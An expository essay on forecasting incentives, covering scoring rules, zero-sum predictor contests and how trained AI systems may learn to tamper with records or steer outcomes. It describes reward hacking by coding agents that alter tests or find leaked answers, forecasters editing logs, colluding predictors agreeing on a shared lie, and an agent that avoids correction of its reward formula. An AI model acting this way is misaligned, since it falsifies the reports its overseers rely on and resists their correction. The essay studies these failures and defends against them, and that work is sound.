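Often a forecast affects the outcome only because somebody acts on it. The user can then list the actions she might take, ask for a probability under each, and score the forecast for the action she chose. Boeken and colleagues call the event *forecast-invariant* if the forecast has no further effect on it once the action is known. Conditional forecasts can solve the problem of self-defeating public warnings. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast is for many cases, and distancing always works, no unconditional forecast is correct. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do.

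The forecaster can still influence the choice of action. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied this problem in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each option and the sponsor then picks one. Suppose a firm can run one of two campaigns and picks the one with the higher forecast. Campaign A succeeds with probability 0.5 and campaign B with probability 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the firm picks A and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she forecasts 0.2 for A and the correct 0.25 for B, the firm picks B and her expected loss falls to $0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$. Her false forecast for A is never scored because the firm doesn't run A.

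Othman and Sandholm proved that when the user takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule removes the expert's reward for influencing that choice. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the user need not say which she prefers. They also constructed an asymmetric rule that works for one expert, but found that in markets with several traders, a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

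### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, let the user choose partly at random. She gives every action some probability of being chosen, takes one, and divides the score by the probability with which she took it. If she takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_a$ and $L_a$ is the expected loss of the forecast for $a$, the forecaster's total expected loss is

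$$\sum_a \pi_a \times \frac{L_a}{\pi_a} = \sum_a L_a$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the firm takes the better-looking campaign 99 percent of the time and the other 1 percent of the time:

| Forecasts for A and B | Expected loss without division | Expected loss with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 0.249 | 0.4375 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.5275 |

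Choosing at random isn't enough without the division, because the forecaster's lie is rarely exposed and so she loses little on average by telling it. The division makes each exposure count 100 times.

That makes the forecaster's reward erratic and, as with erasure, makes a false record of a rare case very valuable. The user also has to know the exact probabilities and be willing to take every action on the list occasionally, including terrible ones. She could take the terrible ones very rarely, but a developer training an AI model would then need an enormous amount of data before the model learned anything from those cases.

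### Paying for success or only for correctness

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even when the event is forecast-invariant. In the campaign example, the forecast for the chosen action was at least correct. But if there are no limits on how the user chooses, the user may pick a hard-to-predict action whenever the forecasts are honest, and an easy-to-predict one when the forecaster lies about that easy action in a particular way. The forecaster then scores better by giving a false forecast for the action the user takes. Boeken and colleagues propose two solutions.

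One is to pay the forecaster according to the user's own benefit from the outcome. Let $U$ be that benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, $a_F$ the action that looks best according to the forecast $F$, and $S'$ a proper score between 0 and 1. The forecaster receives

$$U(a_F, y) + \Delta \cdot S'(F_{a_F}, y)$$

where $\Delta$ is smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two actions. The benefit term gives the forecaster a reason to steer the user to the best action. On its own it would also reward false forecasts that lead to the same choice, so the small accuracy term makes honesty about the chosen action strictly better.

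In the campaign example, the benefit is 1 for a success and the gap is 0.25, so the firm can set $\Delta = 0.2$ and use 1 minus the Brier loss for $S'$. An honest forecaster expects a score of $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.65$. Talking A down so that the firm picks B would lower her expected score to 0.41, and reporting a 90 percent chance for A would lower it to 0.62. She can still misreport B's chances without lowering her score, as long as B looks worse than A.

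The firm has to know that the gap exists and be able to express what it wants as a number. The payment also gives the forecaster a direct stake in the campaign's success. The firm will be pleased if she helps the campaign succeed, but she gains just as much by falsely recording a failed campaign as a success.

The other way out is to subtract the uncertainty term from the Brier loss, which leaves only $(p-q)^2$. The user doesn't know $q$, but she can estimate it if she applies the same forecast to many similar cases. If the event happens in a share $\hat{q}$ of $n$ cases, the corrected loss is

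$$(p-\hat{q})^2 - \frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{n-1}$$

The fraction removes the error from estimating $q$, so the average is right even for small $n$. With several actions, the user needs at least two outcomes for each one.

Suppose the first town's forecaster announces 1 for 100 similar fundraising campaigns and 80 succeed. Her corrected loss is 0.038. If she announces 0.6 and 60 succeed, her corrected loss is slightly below zero, so exaggerating no longer improves her score. This method doesn't require forecast-invariance, as long as some correct forecast exists. In the bank example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all have an expected corrected loss of zero. The newspaper's system would no longer get a better score from a run, but it would have no incentive to avoid one.

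The corrected loss also removes the reward for steering with a sluice, since an honest forecaster gains nothing when the event becomes more certain. But it removes the reward for knowledge too. In Murphy's terms, it measures reliability and ignores resolution, so a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning scores as well as one with a rainfall model. A town could compensate by making the comparison separately for days with heavy and light rain upstream, but this works only for signs of a flood that the town can observe.

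Conditional forecasts also help with retraining, which may not otherwise produce the forecast with the lowest loss. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining on unlimited data gives a correct conditional forecast if the event is forecast-invariant and every action has some chance of being chosen. That forecast is stable and optimal by the corrected measure.

Forecast-invariance is a strong assumption, as Boeken and colleagues acknowledge. A patient who hears that an operation will probably fail may stop following the doctor's advice after surgery, and then the forecast affects the outcome even though the action is the same.

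### Two predictors in a zero-sum contest

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, cancels the uncertainty term by using a second predictor. Each predictor gives a forecast for every action, the user picks an action, and each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. With Brier loss, the expected difference for the chosen action is

$$L_1 - L_2 = (p_1 - q)^2 - (p_2 - q)^2$$

The uncertainty term $q(1-q)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. An outcome that is easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

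Hudson illustrates the problem with an intensive-care ward that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. A certain type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A single unconditional forecast then has these results:

| Stated risk | Extra care | True risk | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
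| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No forecast is correct, and ordinary retraining would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the lowest loss is exactly 70 percent. At that forecast, the patients don't receive the care, and 90 percent of them die.

Asking for one forecast if the ward gives extra care and another if it doesn't fails to remove the reward for influence. An honest predictor reports 20 percent with the care and 90 percent without it, so the ward gives the care and the expected loss is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. If the predictor instead reports 95 percent with the care and 90 percent without it, the care looks harmful. The ward then withholds it, and the expected loss falls to $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

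Suppose instead that two predictors compete, and the ward judges each option by the more favourable of their two forecasts for it. If both tell the lie, their scores are equal. If one switches to the truth, the ward sees its forecast of 20 percent and gives the care. The honest predictor's loss is then 0.16 and the liar's is 0.72, so the honest predictor wins by 0.56. Lying in the other direction also fails. If one predictor is honest and the other claims a risk of only 10 percent without care, the ward withholds the care and the liar loses by 0.64.

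Hudson proves this in general for two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium (a set of forecasts in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own), the user takes the action she prefers, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The user can decide by judging each action by its most favourable forecast. With two predictors, she can also average the forecasts, or pick one predictor at random and believe it.

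Forecasts for actions that the user doesn't take may still be somewhat wrong. She can make the predictors report honestly on these too by always choosing an action on which they disagree, if there is one, but then the slightest random error would decide what she does. It is safer to choose at random among the good actions only. Unlike the 2011 method, this never requires her to take a disastrous one.

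The list of actions has to be detailed. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictor can still influence what she orders there. The user can search a long list by splitting it in half, asking which half leads to the better result, and repeating the process with that half, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons. Hudson also shows that if the predictor first names the action it expects the user to choose, a single comparison between that action and all the others is enough.

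### Training models to compete

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated user had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions that looked better. Training took into account how each network's forecasts affected the user's choice, so it directly rewarded influence.

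Without a contest, the networks became the most accurate of all on the actions that the user took, because they pushed her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and at that point the user's benefit stopped growing. With the zero-sum score, overall accuracy and benefit both kept rising, and the differences between the two methods were statistically significant on both measures. A developer who checked accuracy only on the chosen actions would have preferred the manipulative networks.

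A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate and compared three ways of training them to stop. The first ignored the forecast's effect on the user's choice. The second made a network compete against an exact copy of itself, and worked about equally well because it led to nearly the same adjustments. The third made a network compete against a slightly different version of itself, produced by randomly switching off some of its connections. This third method reduced manipulation faster and further than the first, and the difference was significant, but its advantage over the second was not significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements give the more accurate version an incentive to have the disputed action chosen. The results stayed much the same when Hudson used Brier loss, averaged the forecasts or added more predictors.

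A developer who controls the whole training process could therefore get most of the benefit without a contest, by ignoring the forecast's effect. The contest matters more when a system works out which forecast will score best. The small networks in the experiment didn't do that, so the evidence for that case comes only from the proof.

### Predictors that differ or cooperate

The proof assumes that both predictors have the same information. Suppose instead that the second predictor on the ward has no information and always predicts 50 percent, and that the ward averages the two forecasts. The second predictor's Brier loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so the first predictor's score is 0.25 minus its own loss, and it is again rewarded for influence. If the first predictor reports honestly, the ward gives the care and the predictor wins by 0.09. If it predicts 95 percent with care and 90 percent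 without, the averages are 72.5 and 70 percent, the ward withholds the care, and the predictor wins by 0.16. Misreporting gains it 0.07, the same as when it had no rival.

Hudson is less worried about the assumption of equal information when the predictors are two copies of one AI model, because both copies have the same information. The experiments with slightly different versions support this, but those versions differed only by random noise, and two human experts with different sources would be a harder test. A predictor can also expect to win the contest only if it knows more than its rival, and the guarantee fails in that case.

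The other assumption is that each predictor acts alone. Because their scores always add up to zero, the two can't both gain by cooperating, but telling the same lie doesn't lower either score. If both have some other reason to want the care withheld, they can agree on a lie that leads to this and still score zero each. The ward's only protection is that either predictor would gain 0.56 by breaking the agreement, and two copies of a model that reason alike may not break it. Cooperation can also help the user. With three or more predictors and averaged forecasts, one honest predictor may be unable to change the decision alone. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that the right action is still chosen if honest predictors can act as a group.

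The contest also creates a new motive for a predictor that can act on the world, which is to make its rival wrong. A river forecaster whose rival says 0.3 could say 0.9, open the sluice and win by up to 0.48. She could gain just as much by editing the gauge log.

### What each method costs the user

| Method | What the user has to provide | Reward for opening a sluice or editing the record |
|---|---|---|
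| Counterfactual oracle | Some answers that nobody reads | Remains for erased cases |
| Fixed salary with audits | An auditor who can tell what the forecaster believed | Gone, but deceiving the auditor pays |
| Choosing at random | Occasional use of worse actions | Remains, and is largest for rare actions |
| Paying for the user's benefit | Her preferences as numbers | Remains for results she wants |
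| Scoring correctness only | Several outcomes for each forecast | Remains only for making a false forecast look right |
| Zero-sum contest | A second predictor with the same information | Remains if it hurts the rival |

To compare the drawbacks of these methods, suppose the intensive-care ward has 10,000 patients of the type described. With a counterfactual oracle that erases 1 percent of the answers, 100 patients would get no extra care because nobody read their forecast, and about 70 of them would die who would have lived with that care. Choosing at random would cause the same number of deaths if the ward withheld care from 1 percent of the patients. A second copy of the prediction model requires only more computing time, so the contest is clearly preferable on this ward if the two copies actually compete.

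Erasure suits the fundraising website better, provided that the website re-measures the erased outcomes. Erasing 100 of 10,000 forecasts does little harm, and the website may have no list of actions to ask about, because thousands of donors each decide for themselves. Audits best suit human experts who leave notes and emails behind and have reasons other than their pay to find out what will happen.

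## When a trained AI system learns to tamper or steer

A system may never learn a behaviour that would raise its score. For example, a language model trained on old newspapers would score better if someone rewrote the newspapers to match its guesses, but nothing in its training leads it to bring this about. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. The scoring rule and the system's access to the world determine which incentives are present, and the training procedure strongly affects which are revealed.

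### What each kind of training reinforces

In supervised learning on past data, the model is trained on a file of questions with settled answers. The model outputs a probability, a program computes the loss, and the training algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This calculation treats the stored answer as a constant, and the model's prediction about a flood in 2019 doesn't change the file, so training favours neither tampering nor steering. It favours anything that helps predict the stored answers, including knowledge of rain, leaked answers and consistent errors in the gauge. If branches jam the gauge in every storm, the model learns to predict a dry record on stormy days.

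A model may still steer outcomes after training, even if no developer trained it on the effects of its predictions. Hudson lists four ways this could happen. First, the model might learn to compare possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. Second, it might learn from purely historical data and then be deployed with information that its predictions change events. Third, developers or markets might select among models by their results. Fourth, someone might build powerful models by a method that doesn't adjust parameters in this way. The first two are hard to notice in advance, because a model that searches for the best-scoring forecast gives honest answers until people start to react to them.

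When a developer retrains a model on data gathered since its release, the model may have influenced the answers in that data. Each round of training still treats those answers as fixed, so the model adapts to its own influence but isn't rewarded for it, and it may settle at a performatively stable forecast. Similarly, if the released model has edited the gauge log, the next version learns to predict an edited log, but this doesn't make it more inclined to edit. But if the developer keeps only the best-scoring transcripts of the model's work and trains the next version to imitate them, the selected transcripts will include ones in which the model edited the log or opened the sluice. The next version will then do both more often.

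Retraining data can also make a model look better than it is. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing and potential users both react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users fulfil the predictions and potential users defy them. The developer has data only on existing users, so the model looks accurate but will fail on new ones.

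Reinforcement learning is the set-up that most directly favours both tampering and steering, because it makes a system's actions more likely if a high reward follows. Suppose the forecaster is a language model with tools, and it makes eight attempts at the same day's forecast in a simulated river town. In seven attempts it only states a probability, with a loss of 0.21. In the eighth it also edits the log and gets a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.184. A common procedure compares each attempt with this average, so it strengthens whatever the model did in the eighth attempt in proportion to 0.184 and weakens what it did in each of the others in proportion to 0.026. The numbers would be the same if the model had achieved a loss of 0 by opening the sluice, because the procedure receives the score but no information about how the model got it.

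Training can strengthen an action only if the model tries it at least once. If the model edits the log in one attempt out of 10,000, that will happen about ten times in 100,000 attempts, and each success makes the next one more likely.

Whether training rewards steering depends less on the training method than on whether the outcomes are still open. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on past prediction-market questions and related news headlines. No forecast could change those outcomes, so reinforcement learning rewarded steering no more than supervised learning would have. Live training can reward steering because the outcomes are not yet settled. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) cites one such environment, FutureWorld, which rewards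 forecasting systems based on real-world outcomes as they arrive. A system in live training that can only read web pages has little chance of affecting outcomes, but one that can post messages or trade has more.

Finally, a developer may train many models and keep the one with the lowest loss. This comparison reflects each model's influence on events, even if the model's own training doesn't. If one of a hundred models happens to forecast in a way that makes events more predictable, it will have a lower loss than the others, and the developer will keep it.

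### A test from 2020

Krueger and colleagues built two very small tests to find out which training procedures reveal such an incentive. In the first, a predictor guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average 0, so the intended answer is 0 for each. But if the second guess is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it one step later by the whole variance of the first number. If that variance is 1, the reduction is about four times the increase.

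The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent (the usual word for a system that takes actions) plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. The developer sets the algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should defect every time. An agent that cooperates fails the test, because it has learned to give up current reward to improve its own future circumstances.

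Learners trained with plain gradient training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and varies their settings. In large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the reward stayed the same. Frequent replacement made failure more likely. Learners also failed when an outer loop adjusted them to raise their total reward over several steps.

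Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the second test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. Because its estimates ignore the previous move, it can value cooperating as highly as defecting. Five runs are too few to say how often this happens, but they show that an instruction to ignore the future doesn't always prevent it.

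The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits the benefits of its investment. With swapping, results on both tests were close to those of plain training, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Some change was guaranteed because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they were shown, so the experiment tested how much the training procedure added.

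### Reading both incentives off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows which rewards a system could reach and how. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it makes that decision.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a forecasting agent as a policy with a set of actions, tools, a memory and a final step that produces the forecast. For the river town, one square is enough. It covers both the stated probability and the use of tools. The circles are the rain, the river and the log, and the diamond is the score. Rain affects the river, the river affects the log, and the log affects the score. The decision has three solid arrows of its own, which give three paths to the score:

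$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \text{river} \rightarrow \text{log} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

$$\text{decision} \rightarrow \text{log} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

The first path exists because the stated probability enters the formula, and an honest forecaster uses only this path. A dotted arrow from the rain to the decision makes genuine improvement possible along it. The second path is steering, either by the sluice or by an announcement that engineers react to, and the third is tampering.

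Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the event to the reward after any dotted arrows that carry useless information are deleted. Without that path, the system can't gain from a change in the event. To act on the incentive, the system also needs a path from its decision to the event. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) derives the same two conditions for intention. An agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward; otherwise, any effect it has on the outcome is a side effect.

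A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. The sluice, for example, may be too small to matter. The diagram is still a useful checklist. Locking the sluice removes the arrow into the river but not the one into the log, and making the log read-only does the reverse.

The 2019 paper applies the method to a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers. The system's prediction that a company will go bankrupt can be self-fulfilling, like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, so a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle always breaks this path, by removing the arrow from the world to the reward when people read the answer and the arrow from the answer to the world when the answer is erased.

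### Changing the scoring formula and changing its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In the river town, the reward function is the program that computes Brier loss. A forecaster who rewrites the program to return 0 every day tampers with the function, while one who edits the log or heats a sensor tampers with its inputs. Tampering with the function also includes interfering with people's feedback when developers use that feedback to train the reward function.

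The 2021 paper recommends *current reward function optimisation* against the first kind, an idea it traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber. A planning agent using this method predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its current formula. A plan to rewrite the formula tomorrow gets no extra score, because the agent evaluates it with today's formula.

The agent may still have a reason to protect its formula from correction. The paper illustrates this with a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its formula mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles changes the formula directly. The best plans for four types of agent are:

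| Type of agent | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Changes the formula to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses its current formula and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current formula and plans as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user intended | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |

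The second agent avoids correction because correction would make its future self work for a different goal. The third has no reason to resist or seek a change.

The paper recommends *belief-based rewards*, proposed by Bill Hibbard in 2012, to prevent tampering with inputs. These score what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. A formula based on the camera image would reward this. An agent with a good model of the world would not believe the pictures were diamonds, so a formula based on its beliefs would not reward it for putting them there.

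Each guarantee has conditions. For the third agent in the table, the formula must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score the state of the world without regard to later versions of the formula. The first condition fails if other people can inspect the formula, because the agent might then change the formula to persuade them that it will cooperate. For the second agent, the formula must also carry no information about what will happen next. Belief-based rewards require a formula that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that at least sometimes show whether the task is done. Interpreting beliefs is difficult with a language model, because nobody can simply read them from its parameters.

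The first principle is also hard to apply to the language model with eight attempts, because its training doesn't require it to score imagined futures with a formula. The actual program computes the score after the model has acted, so an edit has already taken effect.

Neither principle prevents steering. A forecaster that opens the sluice changes neither the formula nor the gauge, and it correctly believes that the river flooded. The 2021 paper deals only with tampering and leaves open how to choose a reward that describes the task properly.

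### Scoring the outcome as it would have been

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a method that can cover both tampering and steering. The designer names the parts of the world that the system should not use as a means to its reward, which they call *delicate*. Their examples include a person's political views, the market price of an asset and the machinery that computes the reward. During training, the designer scores each action as if the delicate parts had developed as they would have under a default action.

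In the river town, the default would be to leave the sluice alone. This builds the no-influence comparison into training, so the steerer would score worse than if she honestly stated 0.3 every day. If the designer also labels the log as delicate, the score uses the entries the gauge would have made without interference.

In one example, an agent can get an ice cream by a long route, for a reward of 1, or a short route, for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long route. Its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route, because it still responds to changes in the delicate state.

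Someone has to calculate what would have happened. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone can't determine this for effects that unfold over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. The town could do this for the sluice, because working out afterwards what the river would have done, with the rainfall and the releases known, is much easier than forecasting it. Estimating what the donors to a fundraising campaign would have done without a forecast is harder.

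The delicate part also has to be *stable*, meaning the system is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues showed why in the news recommender simulation from 2020, which they ran 100 times for each method. Three versions of their objective slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. But the recommender still shifted those interests without being rewarded for it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

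The same experiment retested context swapping. Users' interests changed less with it at first, because moving between environments slowed the recommenders' learning. The interests ended up changing more once context swapping had made the recommenders more accurate, because accurate recommendations kept showing people the same topics. The result supports the original finding that the remedy doesn't carry over from the small tests.

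### Language models that get around their tests

Most of the recent evidence about language models comes from programming. The developer wants a program that works, and the record is the result of automated tests. A model tampers when it makes that record false, either by altering the tests or by writing a program that recognises them and returns the expected answers. A model that finds the answers in a file it wasn't meant to open has used leakage. Researchers usually count both as *reward hacking*, so a rate of reward hacking can include cases that aren't tampering.

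*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that required tools and recorded how often they exploited a flaw instead of doing the work. The rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
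| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | – | 13.9% |

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to change the constraints of a task to succeed, especially in its harder versions. On tasks that measured performance, some models took shortcuts aimed at the measurement. The behavior of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini fell mainly into the benchmark's "leak" category, which suggests that much of it was closer to leakage than to tampering.

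DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first training it to imitate worked examples. Its high rate fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit flaws, but the models differ in many other ways, and the Claude models with a rate of 0 also went through reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to compare copies of one model trained with and without access to the test files.

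*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three companies' coding agents on 145 clearly stated problems and nine ambiguous ones. All three agents hacked the reward on some of the clear problems, and all did so far more often on the ambiguous ones. When a task doesn't specify the right answer, a model that follows the instructions may still fail the tests, so it has more to gain from a shortcut. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so each one changes the rate by 11 percentage points. The study also found that the rate of reward hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

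*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on twenty coding tasks. On 18 of the tasks, at least one model tried to cheat, and more models tended to try when a task was at the limit of what they could solve. On one task, every model was flagged for searching through installed software packages, which the study considers ordinary engineering rather than cheating. The study also concludes that earlier reports of reward hacking by Claude models no longer apply to recent ones.

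Twenty tasks are a narrow basis for such a conclusion. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted ways to cheat in 21 text games and found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. So a cheating rate of 0 on one benchmark is weak evidence about the rate on another. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

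None of this shows whether models steer. A programming test can't show whether a forecaster would leave the target event alone, as it is supposed to, because in programming the model's job is to change that event by making the program work. There seems to be no published experiment that gave a forecasting model tools that could change an outcome and measured whether it used them. The closest evidence comes from the news recommender simulation and from Hudson's small networks, which learned to manipulate a simulated user.

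Such an experiment would not be difficult to set up. A developer could train a language model on forecasts in a simulated town, give it access to a sluice and a log, and lock each of them in some of the runs. Comparing the losses across conditions would show how much of any improvement came from each route.

### Whether a trained system pursues reward

The diagrams show what would raise a system's reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that we can infer little from this about what a trained system will do. In his account, reward is a signal that changes the system's parameters, and the system need not aim at it or even represent it. If the forecaster earned its rewards by checking the rain upstream and never edited the log, training strengthened its habit of checking the rain but gave it no tendency to edit the log, however large the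 reward for doing so would be. A system clever enough to see that editing the log would earn it a high reward might also see that the reward would change its habits, and avoid editing the log for that reason.

This is a good objection to any argument that predicts behaviour directly from a path in a diagram, but it is a weaker objection to the theory itself. Everitt and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that they focus "solely on outer alignment", meaning what the training objective rewards, not what goals the trained network ends up with. They also expect the results to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use the incentives.

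Designers build some systems to aim for a high score. A program that considers many possible forecasts, predicts the score of each and gives the one with the highest predicted score will exaggerate whenever it predicts that an exaggerated forecast will score higher. In Hudson's first pathway, an ordinary network might learn to choose forecasts this way on its own.

A system can also learn to tamper without aiming at reward. In the example with eight attempts, the model may have edited the log by chance or out of misplaced helpfulness, and training reinforced the edit either way. Turner's account predicts this. His objection therefore holds only if the system never tries tampering during training, and many models do try similar actions on the programming benchmarks.

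The 2020 tests show the same thing in much simpler systems. The predictor in the first test consists of two adjustable numbers, so it can't have a goal. Population-based training still led it to give up accuracy now for an easier task later, because the procedure kept copying the predictors that had done so. As Turner would expect, plain training didn't have this effect, even though the incentive was the same.

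How far a learned habit extends is still disputed. A model that has learned to edit one log may do nothing unusual when it gets access to a sluice, whereas a model that has come to pursue its score would look for a way to use the sluice to raise it. The uneven results in the 21 text games fit a narrow habit better, since a general drive for reward should show up in every game. But the researchers also found that some of the planted flaws were harder to discover than others, and a model that pursued its score would also cheat unevenly if it had missed some of them. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by telling the model about every flaw and counting how many it uses.

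## Where analyses merge the three, and which safeguards then fail

"Reward hacking" can refer to tampering, such as editing a log, or to outcome steering, such as opening a sluice. Other fields use terms that are just as broad. These terms do harm when someone applies a result about one route to another. This happens easily with the "manipulation" of prediction markets, because most research on it concerns trades that change neither the event nor the record.

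### Distorting the odds

Suppose a coal company wants to stop a climate law. It buys contracts that pay out if temperatures stay low, and accepts a loss on them, so that the market price makes warming look unlikely. The company has distorted the odds without changing the climate or the thermometers.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studies attacks of this kind, which it defines as "any trade, uninformed by fundamentals, intended to change prices". On 15 October 2004, one investor's sales drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election on the exchange TradeSports from 54 to 10 points within minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the price was no longer statistically different from its starting level. The paper also reports 11 rounds of randomly chosen bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange. Half of their effect on prices disappeared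 within two hours and all of it within twelve.

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found something similar in a 2006 laboratory experiment. They paid some traders extra for a higher price, but the other traders allowed for the bias, so prices stayed as accurate as before. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a theoretical reason. A manipulator trades at bad prices, which attracts informed traders who want to profit from her mistakes. Their trades can make the average price more accurate than it would be without her.

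Other experiments are less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly pushed the price up by 5 points, down by 5 points or not at all in 817 markets on the site Manifold. Other traders undid part of the change, but the rest was still detectable after 60 days. Prices recovered better in markets with many traders or with a matching market on another site, which helps explain why a heavily watched presidential market recovered within minutes. In a laboratory study, Deck, Lin and Porter (2010), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, found that well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to inform observers, whereas *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* (2008) had found no such harm. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that even the suspicion of manipulation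 led managers to distrust accurate prices and choose worse policies.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with a large budget and a fixed, mistaken opinion. The whale needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful price error, but this threshold depends on how wrong the whale is. According to the paper's formula, the lasting price error is the whale's share of the money times the error in its opinion. The simulated whale was wrong by 10 points, so a 40 percent share moved the price by 4 points. By the same formula, a whale that was wrong by 40 points would need only 10 percent of the money to move the price as far.

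### Why the reassurance does not carry over

In all of these studies, the trades change neither the event nor its record. Smart and colleagues simulate an election that follows a random path no trade can affect, and they leave any effect of the market on voters to later research.

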